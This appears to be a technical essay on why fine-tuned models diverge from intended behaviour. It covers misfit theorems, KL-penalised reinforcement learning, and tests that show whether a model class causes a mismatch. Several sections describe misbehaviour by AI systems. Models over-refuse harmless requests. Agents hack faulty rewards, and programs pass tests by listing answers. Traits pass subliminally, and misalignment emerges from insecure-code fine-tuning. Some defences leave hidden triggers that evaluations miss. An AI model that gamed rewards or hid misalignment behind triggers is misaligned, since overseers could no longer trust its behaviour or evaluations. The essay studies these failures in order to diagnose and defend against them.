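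The link between KL and forgetting could still hold, because smaller steps may also keep the model closer to its starting point. Joshi and colleagues instead undermine the claim that supervised training has to move the model far from that point. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the settings for supervised training and still found a gap between it and reinforcement learning, but they used a smaller model and may not have tried the combinations that worked best for Joshi and colleagues. It is also possible that KL doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised training did, and suggests that this may help explain reinforcement learning's advantage where differences in output don't fully predict forgetting.

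### Subliminal learning

The starting point may also explain how a model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

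The two-weight model shows why a shared starting point could cause this. Suppose a teacher starts at a = b = 0 and training takes it to a = b = 1. A student that sees only the teacher's scores for requests with both features learns only that a + b = 2. If it starts from the same weights as the teacher, it also ends at a = b = 1, so it matches the teacher's scores on photography questions absent from its training data. A student that starts at a = 1.5 and b = −0.5 ends at a = 2 and b = 0, and gives those questions twice the teacher's score. The comparison with the cat experiment is loose, because the teacher there got its trait from a prompt rather than from a change in its weights.

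Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends heavily on the parameterisation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen student on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, wolves appeared in 8.9% of the student's answers about animals. After training with LoRA, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank that produced the strongest effect differed for other animals, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

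The system prompt mattered just as much. A student trained with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers at rank 8 when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's own prompt. Most of the effect in Qwen came from the adapter's action on the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which accompanied every training example.

These results apply to small open models, and Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those students used LoRA. In the Qwen experiments, every student started from the same model as its teacher, but some showed no effect, so a shared starting model was not enough to pass on the trait. The adapter's rank helped determine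 whether a student that learned the numbers also picked up the preference for wolves.

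## Can a narrower class bring a model closer to the intended behaviour?

If the training objective is wrong, a model that fits it perfectly also learns its mistakes. A model from a narrower class that can't express those mistakes may end up closer to what the developers wanted.

In an example with twelve requests, seven are dangerous and five are harmless. The correct danger score is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a harmless one. The annotators score the dangerous requests correctly, but they also give a 1 to three harmless requests that contain a weapon word. Their labels have a mean squared error of 3/12, or 0.25.

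If the model can respond to the user's intent but not to individual words, it has one score for dangerous requests and one for harmless requests. The scores that best fit the labels are 1 for dangerous requests and 0.6 for harmless ones. The misfit, which is the mean squared distance between the labels and the closest function in the class, is (3 · 0.4² + 2 · 0.6²)/12 = 0.10. The model's error against the correct scores is 5 · 0.6²/12 = 0.15. The training labels have an error of 0.25, so the model is more accurate than its labels by 0.10, which equals the misfit.

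### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this. They wanted to explain a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, did better than GPT-2. For a student model trained on imperfect labels, they show that

student's squared error ≤ labels' squared error − misfit.

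If the labels have an error of 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. The theorem assumes that the class is convex (it contains every weighted average of two of its functions), that it includes the correct function, and that the student finds the best fit with unlimited data. The class is convex if training changes only a model's last linear layer, but not in general if it changes the whole network.

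In the proof, the labels, the student and the truth are three points, and squared error is the squared distance between them. The student is the point in the class closest to the labels. Because the class is convex and contains the truth, the line segment from the student to the truth lies inside it. If the angle at the student were less than 90°, a small step along that segment would reach a point in the class closer to the labels, which is impossible. The angle is therefore at least 90°, so the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. In a linear class like the one with two scores, the angle is exactly 90° and the gain equals the misfit.

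The table shows what happens in the example when the class is larger or smaller.

| What the model can respond to | Misfit | Labels' error − misfit | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and weapon words | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intent only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Neither (one score for everything) | 0.139 | 0.111 | 0.306 |

A model that can also respond to weapon words copies the annotators, so it does no better than they do. A model with a single score can't represent the intended behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the model does worse than the labels. Developers who have only the labels can't detect this failure from the misfit (how far the model's outputs are from the labels), because the misfit is larger for the single-score model than for the model that responds to intent.

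Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem for classes that come close to the truth without containing it. If the best member of the class has a squared error of ε, the bound grows by a term proportional to √ε. With ε = 0.01, this term is 0.1 times a constant, which could cancel the whole gain in the example. Finite data adds further terms, and a hundred times as many examples only cuts them to about a third.

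A smaller squared error also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. If the model refuses every request with a score above 0.5, it refuses all five harmless requests, while the annotators would have refused three. With a threshold of 0.7, it would answer all five.

### Tests and extensions

In one experiment, Charikar and colleagues gave the student exactly the right features and trained only a linear layer on top. The gain matched the misfit almost perfectly, but the two must be equal, apart from sampling and optimisation errors, whenever a linear class contains the true function.

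The tests on molecules are more informative. The student was a 12-layer pretrained network, and the labels came from two-layer networks of different sizes. The gain again followed the misfit closely. But on a dataset about how well molecules dissolve in fats, the simple bound failed for all eight labellers, as one would expect if the class didn't quite contain the true function. The student's error exceeded the labels' error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17. That difference between the labels' error and the misfit was still useful for choosing a student, because the student with the smallest difference also had the smallest true error.

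In simulations with the two networks' roles swapped, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a swap when pretraining data were scarce, because the eight-layer student then learned worse features than the two-layer labeller. A large misfit can therefore mean either that the student did not copy the labeller's mistakes or that it failed to learn what the labeller got right.

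Later work extends the theorem beyond squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) covers classification with the cross-entropy loss and measures the misfit as a KL divergence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for divergences between output distributions, and warns that a strong student can overfit weak labels if it trains for too long. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested three series of language models on mathematics problems and found that strong students did learn their labellers' errors. Removing the wrong labels didn't fully fix this, because the remaining questions prepared the students less well for hard problems.

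But a student that fits its training labels almost exactly can still have lower error than the labeller on new inputs. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves this for cases where the same student would have almost no error if it trained on correct labels. Charikar and colleagues' first theorem concerns the misfit over all inputs, which can be large even when the student fits a small training sample almost exactly.

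A narrower class isn't always better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises the earlier theorems for assuming that the student's class contains the true function, so they can't explain why students need to be large. In its own analysis, larger students are more likely to outperform their labellers, although the gain eventually levels off.

### Larger agents and wrong rewards

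In reinforcement learning, a faulty reward has the same role as the wrong labels. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned more of the faulty reward but less of the true one. In four of these cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

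One traffic agent controlled cars that were joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the agent's reward was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down, but the stopped cars made no progress.

Even a tiny network can stop a car by outputting "brake" in every situation, so the small networks may have failed to find the harmful policy even though their class contained something close to it. Pan and colleagues also enlarged both the policy network and the network that estimates future rewards, and enlarging the second can make training more effective. In the Atari game, longer training alone eventually lowered the true reward. The experiments therefore show a danger of stronger optimisation more clearly than a benefit of smaller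 classes.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a faulty reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true chance that an answer is acceptable and s is an irrelevant feature that raters reward. Suppose α = 0.5 and the base model gives two answers equally often. Answer A has q = 0.8 and s = 0, so its reward is 0.4. Answer B has q = 0.4 and s = 1, so its reward is 0.7. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the target gives B 95% of the time, and the chance of an acceptable answer falls from 60% to 42%. A class that can't shift probability between A and B would stay at 60%, but it also couldn't make A more common after the developers corrected the reward.

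Using a small hypothesis class does little by itself to prevent a language model from learning harmful behaviour. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough to produce the emergent misalignment that Soligo and colleagues studied, so even that tiny class contains the harmful solution.

### Blocking one kind of generalisation

Instead of using a smaller model, developers can try to exclude only the unwanted behaviour. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this inside the network. Developers first find directions in the model's internal state that represent an unwanted concept. During training, they replace each state h with

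h′ = h − Σ (h · v) v,

where the sum runs over directions v of length 1 at right angles to each other. If h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). Training then can't lower the loss by using that direction at those points in the network. It can still use other directions that have a similar effect.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared concept ablation with several alternatives in nine set-ups, each with training data that showed one desired and one undesired trait. In one set-up, the data contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French but not to give dangerous advice. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the paper's own method, but the confidence intervals were wide and the results varied a lot between set-ups.

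One method first trains a LoRA adapter to produce the undesired trait, using different data. This adapter is then frozen and kept attached while a second adapter learns the task, and removed afterwards. Because the model already produces the undesired trait with the first adapter in place, the second has less to gain from learning it. In one test, models trained only on French text in a cipher learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the benefit came from what the first adapter had learned. But across the methods tested, stronger suppression of the undesired trait often meant that the model learned less of the desired one.

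Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models:

- A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to the original model's.
- LDIFS does the same for the model's internal states.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the internal state during training and removes it afterwards.
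- An inoculation prompt tells the model to be evil during training only.
- Interleaving mixes in good answers on other subjects, amounting here to 5% of the data.

In a stronger version of interleaving, the researchers left out refusals and selected good answers to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over four harmful datasets, along with results for three harmless tasks. The altered arithmetic task swaps the meanings of symbols such as + and ×. The mathematics task used reinforcement learning on a three-billion-parameter model.

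| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | Altered arithmetic | Questions in Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% | – |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
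| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% | – |

The second column measures how well the model learned the narrow task, so a targeted defence should leave these scores unchanged. The KL penalty nearly halved them and stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic at all. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training data, where it directly penalises the changes the model is supposed to learn. Soligo and colleagues applied theirs only to other subjects and got a narrow solution with almost no loss on the training task. The penalty on the training data doesn't block every new skill, since the model still learned to answer questions in Faroese after starting at 0%.

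The persona vector worked very well with imitation but very badly with reinforcement learning. The small model solved 66.3% of the mathematics problems before any fine-tuning, and far fewer after reinforcement learning with the vector.

Selected interleaving, which did best overall, changes the training objective rather than narrowing the hypothesis class. It adds examples that a broadly misaligned policy would fit badly. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between the defences mean little.

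### Finding a way around the restriction

A restriction on a few features works only if the class has no other way to produce the same behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal state into tens of thousands of features. In one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they found 20 features that could cause misalignment in an aligned model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then added a penalty to the training loss whenever fine-tuning moved one of these features in the harmful direction.

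After one pass through the data, misalignment was 93% lower on average across six domains. The models were only 4% worse at the narrow task, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. With further passes, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

Freezing all the later layers didn't prevent this. Misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the internal state at the penalised layer with the original model's, so the earlier layers were probably producing it through features that weren't penalised. They searched the same layer again and found more features that controlled misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The original penalty had made the harmful solution harder to reach but hadn't removed it from the class.

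### When a restriction hides a faulty objective

The model that responds only to intent answers all five harmless requests correctly when its threshold is set at 0.7, so a team that trains it may never notice that the annotators were wrong about weapon words. If the team later trains a larger model on the same labels, that model can reproduce the mistake in full. Pan and colleagues' traffic reward has the same problem, since a developer who tested it only on small networks would have seen cars merging normally.

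A defence can also make misbehaviour depend on cues that an evaluation doesn't include. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. The models could then pass standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the coding data. Kaczér and colleagues' results with interleaved data may have the same weakness, because they measured general misalignment with only eight questions in three formats.

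Inoculation prompts leave similar triggers. Riché and colleagues found that models trained with these prompts could misbehave in response to a prompt that negated the original instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." The basic version of their method produced no new triggers in three set-ups, and an automated search in two of them also found none. A variant that retained more of the desired trait produced several triggers, but they were weaker than those produced by inoculation prompts.

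### Wrong values, right choices

A hypothesis class that is far from the truth can still lead to the right decisions. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and observes its reward. In one example, two options have true rewards of 20 and 3, but the learner assumes that the first is worth three times as much as the second, so its class contains only estimates of the form (3θ, θ).

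Observing only the first option gives θ = 6.7, and observing only the second gives θ = 3. Any mixture gives a value in between, so the learner always correctly rates the first option higher.

The same is true if the rewards are 20 and 18. Every estimate in the class is then wrong by at least 8.5 on one of the options, over four times the real difference between them. The learner's estimates range from (20, 6.7) to (54, 18), depending on how often it tries each option, but it always ranks the first option higher. The class is harmless here only because this built-in ranking happens to be right. If the rewards were 18 and 20, the ranking would be wrong, and no amount of data would correct it.

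Banerjee and Gopalan give a general test for linear classes with d parameters. The test fits the class exactly to every set of d options that determines the parameters. If all of these fits rank the best option first, so does the fit to any mixture of observations. Two standard algorithms then lose a total reward of order √T over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best option, so their average loss per round shrinks towards zero however wrong the estimated values are.

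This guarantee applies to learners that mostly choose the option with the highest estimate. A language model trained with a KL penalty gives each answer a probability that depends on the size of the reward differences, so wrong estimates still affect its behaviour. With rewards of 20 and 18, β = 10 and a base model that gives both answers equally often, the target gives the better answer 55% of the time. The learner's estimates would raise this to between 79% and 97%.

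The three-answer DPO example fails a similar test, because fitting one of its three pairs alone puts the second-best answer first.

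## How can one tell that the class is the cause of a mismatch?

It is easier to show that a hypothesis class is not the cause of a mismatch than to prove that it is. Finding one better policy in the class shows that the run could have done better. To prove that the class is the cause, developers would have to show that no setting of the parameters does better. That takes a line of algebra for a class with a single refusal rate, but nobody can do it for a network with billions of parameters. In practice, developers can rule out the other gaps one at a time and see how much of the mismatch is left.

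### A procedure

Suppose a fine-tuned assistant refuses harmless questions about photography. Developers could look for the cause in this order:

1. Check what the training objective favours. For imitation, look up how the annotators answered similar questions. For reinforcement learning, compute the reward of the refusal and of a good answer. If the refusal does better, there is a specification gap. If the training data contain nothing similar, the objective may not decide between the two, and the problem is a tie.
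2. Compare the loss on the training data with the loss on new data from the same source. A large difference points to an estimation gap, which more data should shrink.
3. Train for longer, with other learning rates and from other starting points. If any run in the same class does better on the training objective, the original run had an optimisation gap.
4. Train the same class on samples from the target itself, where they are available.
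5. Enlarge the class. If the larger class does better, train the original class to imitate the better policy. If that works, the original class contained a close match all along.
6. Change the mix of prompts, and check whether gains on one kind of prompt cost accuracy on another.

The table shows what to expect if only one gap is present. Most real runs have several.

| Test | Specification gap | Estimation gap | Optimisation gap | Approximation gap |
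|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Model copies the unwanted behaviour more exactly | Loss on new prompts falls | Little change, or a worse fit if computing time is fixed | Loss levels off above the target's own loss |
| Longer training, new starts, warm starts | Behaviour stays wrong | Training loss may fall while loss on new prompts rises | Some run reaches a better training loss | All runs stop at about the same training loss |
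| Samples from the target | Model learns the unwanted behaviour | Enough fresh samples close the gap | Gap shrinks if the original run rarely found good outputs | Loss stays above the target's own loss |
| Larger class | Training loss may fall while behaviour gets worse | Loss on new prompts may rise | Could go either way | Training loss falls |
| Changed data mix | Same unwanted behaviour on each kind of prompt | Errors grow on prompts that became rarer | Differences fade with longer training | Gains on some prompts cost accuracy on others |

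### How the tests can mislead

A flat curve after adding data is weak evidence that the class is the limit. If the estimation gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, doubling the data removes only 29% of it, and noise between runs can easily hide that improvement. The steady lead that Swamy and colleagues found for online training was ambiguous for this reason.

With human demonstrations, developers also don't know the lowest loss that any model could reach. The loss includes the entropy of the data, so a loss that levels off at one nat per token may mean that the class is too small, or just that people phrase the same thing in different ways.

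Enlarging the class changes the optimisation too. The best learning rate may change, and many LoRA implementations make the scaling factor γ depend on the rank, so a higher rank also changes the step size. Alderete and colleagues' comparison shows how a poor learning rate can be mistaken for insufficient rank. If the larger class contains the smaller one, its best training loss can't be higher, so a higher training loss in the larger class proves that there is an optimisation gap.

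Raising the rank or unfreezing more layers is a better test of whether the class causes the mismatch than switching to a bigger base model. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, switching the base model also changes the target. A warm start from a different checkpoint does the same unless developers keep measuring the penalty from the original base model.

Agreement between runs from many starting points is also weak evidence that the class is the cause. In Dymetman's toy model, training collapsed at low β from different random base models, but this was partly because optimisation failed to reach the best model in the class. Runs can also reach the same training loss but behave differently on unfamiliar prompts, which indicates that several models in the class fit the training objective equally well, rather than a limit of the class.

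Training on samples from the target avoids the difficulty of finding good outputs by trial and error. With a verifier, developers can easily get these samples by drawing outputs from the base model, keeping every valid one, and keeping each invalid one with probability exp(−1/β), which is 0.7% for β = 0.2. The kept outputs follow the target distribution exactly. The target's own loss is known in this case, and subtracting it from the trained model's loss gives the forward KL.

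In the toy model, the lowest forward KL from the filtered model that the restricted class can achieve is about 1.02 nats. This is purely an approximation gap, because the problem is convex and gradient descent finds the optimum. The policy from reinforcement learning at low β was about 6.3 nats away, so by this measure most of its distance was avoidable within the class.

But this test measures forward KL, whereas reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. If the forward KL is near zero, the class contains a close match. Otherwise, one can infer little about the smallest reverse KL.

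### Measuring the distance from the target

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, developers can measure how far a policy is from the target without ever having a copy of the target. There are two earlier expressions for the objective J, one with the KL from the base model and one with the KL from the target. Setting them equal and dividing by β gives

KL(policy || target) = log Z − E[reward]/β + KL(policy || base).

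Each term on the right comes from samples:

- Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's outputs. For a pass-or-fail reward this is 1 − V + V · e^(1/β), where V is the base model's validity. Dymetman suggests estimating V by running the verifier on a batch of base-model outputs.
- E[reward] is the average reward of the trained policy's outputs.
- KL(policy || base) is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the base model. The outputs have to come from the unmodified policy, since sampling at a lower temperature is sampling from a different one.

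Take a base validity of 0.35 and 1/β = 5. Then Z = 0.65 + 0.35 · e⁵ = 52.6, log Z is about 3.96, and the target's validity is 98.8%. Suppose the trained policy has a validity of 97% and a KL of 2.0 from the base model. Its distance from the target is

3.96 − 5 · 0.97 + 2.0 = 1.11 nats.

The trained policy's validity of 97% is close to the target's 98.8%, but its distribution is far from the target's. An evaluator who looked only at the score would conclude that training had nearly succeeded. The missing validity accounts for only 0.009 nats of the distance, which is how far from the target a policy would be if it had 97% validity and kept the base model's proportions among valid outputs and among invalid ones. Such a policy would have a KL of 0.90 from the base model. The other 1.10 nats come from wrong proportions. For comparison, a policy that dropped two thirds of the target's outputs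 (by probability) and kept the rest in proportion would be log 3, or 1.10 nats, from the target.

For a single prompt, the 1.11 nats are the sum of the approximation and optimisation gaps. (On prompts outside the training data, the figure also includes the estimation gap.) Dymetman separates the two in principle, but the formula gives only the total. That total is still an upper limit on the approximation gap, because the best policy in the class is at least as close to the target as any other policy in it. If a warm start in the same class reaches the same validity with a KL of 1.2 from the base model, its distance from the target is 0.31 nats. The approximation gap is then at most 0.31 nats, and at least 0.80 of the original 1.11 had another cause.

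Distances from the target are comparable only at the same β. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, and a base model that is valid 50% of the time. One policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among valid answers. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. At β = 0.2, their distances from the target are 0.10 and 0.64 nats. At β = 0.05, they are 1.15 and 0.93 nats, so the narrower policy is closer. A small distance at low β therefore doesn't mean that a policy has kept the base model's variety.

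### Why Z can be hard to estimate

With a base validity of 0.35, a thousand samples are enough, because the typical error in log Z is about 0.04. They are too few when valid outputs are rare. Suppose the base model produces a valid output once in 10,000 attempts, and developers choose β ≈ 0.074 so that the target again has a validity of 98.8%. The true log Z is 4.39. A thousand samples contain no valid output about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. If they contain one, the estimate is 6.68.

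These errors lead to very different diagnoses. If a policy is 0.009 nats from its target but the sample contains no successes, the estimated distance would be −4.4 nats, which is clearly wrong because a KL divergence can't be negative. With one success, the estimate would be 2.3 nats, which looks like a serious limit of the class. To estimate V to within about 10%, developers need around 100 valid outputs, which here would take about a million samples.

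Developers could instead estimate Z from the trained policy's outputs, most of which are valid, but the estimate would leave out whatever the policy no longer produces. They would weight each output by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained policy. The base model in the earlier example gives the correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 0.2, a policy that always answers A is 0.30 nats from the target, but estimating Z from that policy's outputs gives a distance of exactly 0 because B never appears.

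Averaging validity over prompts before computing log Z causes another error, because each prompt has its own Z and the formula needs the average of log Z. If the base model solves half of the prompts 69% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average validity is 35%. At 1/β = 5, the average of log Z is 2.77, whereas computing log Z from the average validity gives 3.96. This would add 1.2 nats to every distance, more than the whole distance in the example above.

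### A slow run that looks like a small class

Even an accurate distance can't show whether a run has stopped or is merely slow. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a common reason for slowness is that the reward hardly differs between the outputs the model is likely to produce. Reinforcement learning increases the probability of outputs that score better than average, so the model changes slowly when its likely outputs all score about the same.

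The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is provably at least of order (variance)^(−1/3), ignoring other factors, where the variance is that of the reward over the starting policy's outputs. Cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this bound by ten. For a pass-or-fail reward, the variance is V(1 − V), where V is the probability of passing, so a prompt that the model almost never solves has a very low variance.

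A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still give almost identical scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward can be arbitrarily slow, even in a class that contains every policy and so has an approximation gap of zero.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on different rewards, scaled to be comparable. An existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores without changing any ranking.

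| Reward used in training | Variance | Pairs ranked correctly (starting policy's outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward with shrunken differences | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the reward with shrunken differences raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in the reward used for training was 0.98, though across only a handful of rewards. Every run started from the same model, so a developer who saw only the slowest run and blamed the network's size would have been wrong.

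Replacing the reward also changes the target, so it doesn't cleanly test whether the class is the cause. In the same experiments, learned rewards levelled off sooner in longer training, and the true reward could then fall. A better test is to measure the variance in reward before training and then try another starting policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward can be fast to optimise from one starting policy and extremely slow from another, and in their tests on Pythia and Llama models the best reward model depended on the starting model. Comparison with a bigger base model can also mislead for this reason, since the bigger model may do better because its outputs differ more in reward, even if the smaller model could have represented the same solution.

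A low variance can also mean that there is little to learn. Suppose two equally likely answers have rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. At β = 0.1, the target gives the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so a run that stays near 50% is almost at its target. At β = 0.001, the target gives it 99.995% of the time, so the same run is still far from its target. One can use the distance formula to distinguish these cases.

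### White's information matrix test

Statisticians have tests for whether a class contains the distribution that produced the data. White proposed the best known of these in the same 1982 paper as his convergence theorem, and *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2016) explains how it works. The test compares two measures, both taken at the best fit, of how much information an example carries about the parameters. One is the curvature of the average log-probability, or how sharply it falls as the parameters move away from the best fit. The other is how much the gradient of the log-probability varies between examples. The two are equal if the class contains the true distribution, so a difference too large to be chance shows that the class doesn't contain it.

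The earlier target answers "yes yes" 49% of the time and "no no" 49% of the time. A class that draws both words independently, with one shared probability of "yes", fits it best when that probability is 50%. The curvature there is 8. The gradient is 4 for "yes yes", −4 for "no no" and 0 for mixed answers, so its variance is 0.98 · 16 ≈ 15.7. If the words were independent, half of the answers would be mixed and the variance would be 8, the same as the curvature. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010), a paper on extreme values, uses this one-parameter form and rejects the model when the test statistic exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% threshold.

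But the gradient's variance can equal the curvature even when the class is inadequate. For example, suppose every model in the class refuses all requests at a single rate, and half of the requests are dangerous. At the best fit of 50%, the gradient is 2 for a refusal and −2 for an answer, so its variance is 4, and the curvature is also 4. The test detects no mismatch, although no model in the class can distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones.

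White's full test is hard to apply to language models because the matrices are so large. For the earlier rank-16 adapter, which has 131,072 parameters, the test would compare about 8.6 billion pairs of entries. Golden and colleagues report that it was unstable in practice, possibly because it compares so many quantities. Newer versions compare only a few numbers. *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) presents tests that need only one or two, however complex the model is.

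A smaller comparison doesn't solve the problem of non-unique parameters. Golden and colleagues' theory requires a single best parameter setting and matrices that are positive definite, meaning that every change in the parameters affects the fit. In a LoRA adapter, doubling B and halving A leaves the correction BA unchanged. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give an even smaller example, a network that computes

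γ + δ · σ(α + βx),

where β is an ordinary weight. If δ = 0, α and β can take any values without changing the output. Along such directions, the curvature and the gradient are both zero, so there is nothing to compare, and the standard formula for the size of a chance difference breaks down. Developers could try to leave those directions out, but they would need a different theory to know what difference to expect by chance.

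The test also assumes that training has reached the best fit, but fine-tuning often stops before then. If a network fits its training labels perfectly, there is no misfit to detect. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) points out that the curvature then equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the variance the gradient would have if the labels were drawn from the model's own predictions. The curvature and the gradient's actual variance can agree on the training data however badly the model handles new prompts.

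### Reweighting the prompts

Another kind of specification test changes the mix of inputs. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, call a fitted quantity well-specified if it doesn't depend on where the inputs lie. For example, straight lines fitted to the left and right halves of the data have the same slope if the true relationship is straight, but different slopes if it is curved. Buja and colleagues refitted a model of homelessness in Los Angeles, giving more weight to different neighbourhoods each time. The coefficient for the share of minority residents was negative where that share was low and positive where it was high, so the single coefficient from the original fit was a compromise between the two.

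This test works on the refusal example, where the information matrix test fails, because a single refusal rate changes with the mix of requests, while separate rates for safe and dangerous requests don't. For a language model, the test has to compare answers on a fixed set of prompts rather than parameters, because symmetries such as reordered neurons change the parameters without changing the answers. The test can still mislead when several policies fit equally well, since a new mix may lead to a different one.

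Training time also affects the result. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting the examples changed deep networks early in training, but the effect faded with further passes once the networks could separate the training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, which is large enough to fit every label, training converges to the same solution with or without weights.

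A developer who compared two mixes at step 70 would therefore see a difference and might wrongly blame the class, which can fit all the digits. Waiting until the difference disappears can lead to the opposite mistake, because a network that has memorised its training data gives the same answers on that data under any mix weights, even if the class can't match the target on unseen prompts. Using fresh prompts throughout training would prevent this.

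*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) attributes the fading effect of importance weights to losses such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, rather than to the size of the network. With losses that fall off more slowly, importance weights kept their effect even in models large enough to fit all the data. Byrd and Lipton found that penalties on the size of the model's parameters can similarly preserve the effect. In both cases the result depends on the data mix even though the class contains a perfect fit. Developers should therefore switch off such penalties before changing the mix to test the class.

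## What can an evaluation show about a match with intended behaviour?

An evaluation might support any of three claims about a fine-tuned model, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model scores well on the training objective, that it is close to the target, or that it behaves as the developers intended.

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and give a reward of 1 whenever a program passes three tests. On new problems of the same kind, 97% of its programs pass. This is good evidence that the model usually writes programs that pass, but weak evidence that its distribution of programs is close to the target distribution, because a model can pass almost every time with far less variety than the target has. If training used a KL penalty, developers can calculate how close the two distributions are, but customers who see only the outputs can't, because the calculation requires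 log-probabilities.

For the third claim, developers need a measure that wasn't used in training. They wanted programs that work, but a program can pass three tests by listing the three expected answers. If only 80% of the programs pass a new and broader set of tests, at least 17 of the original 97 percentage points came from programs that earned the reward but don't work. Scoring the outputs with the training reward again would miss these failures, however many problems the evaluation used, because it would repeat the reward's mistakes.

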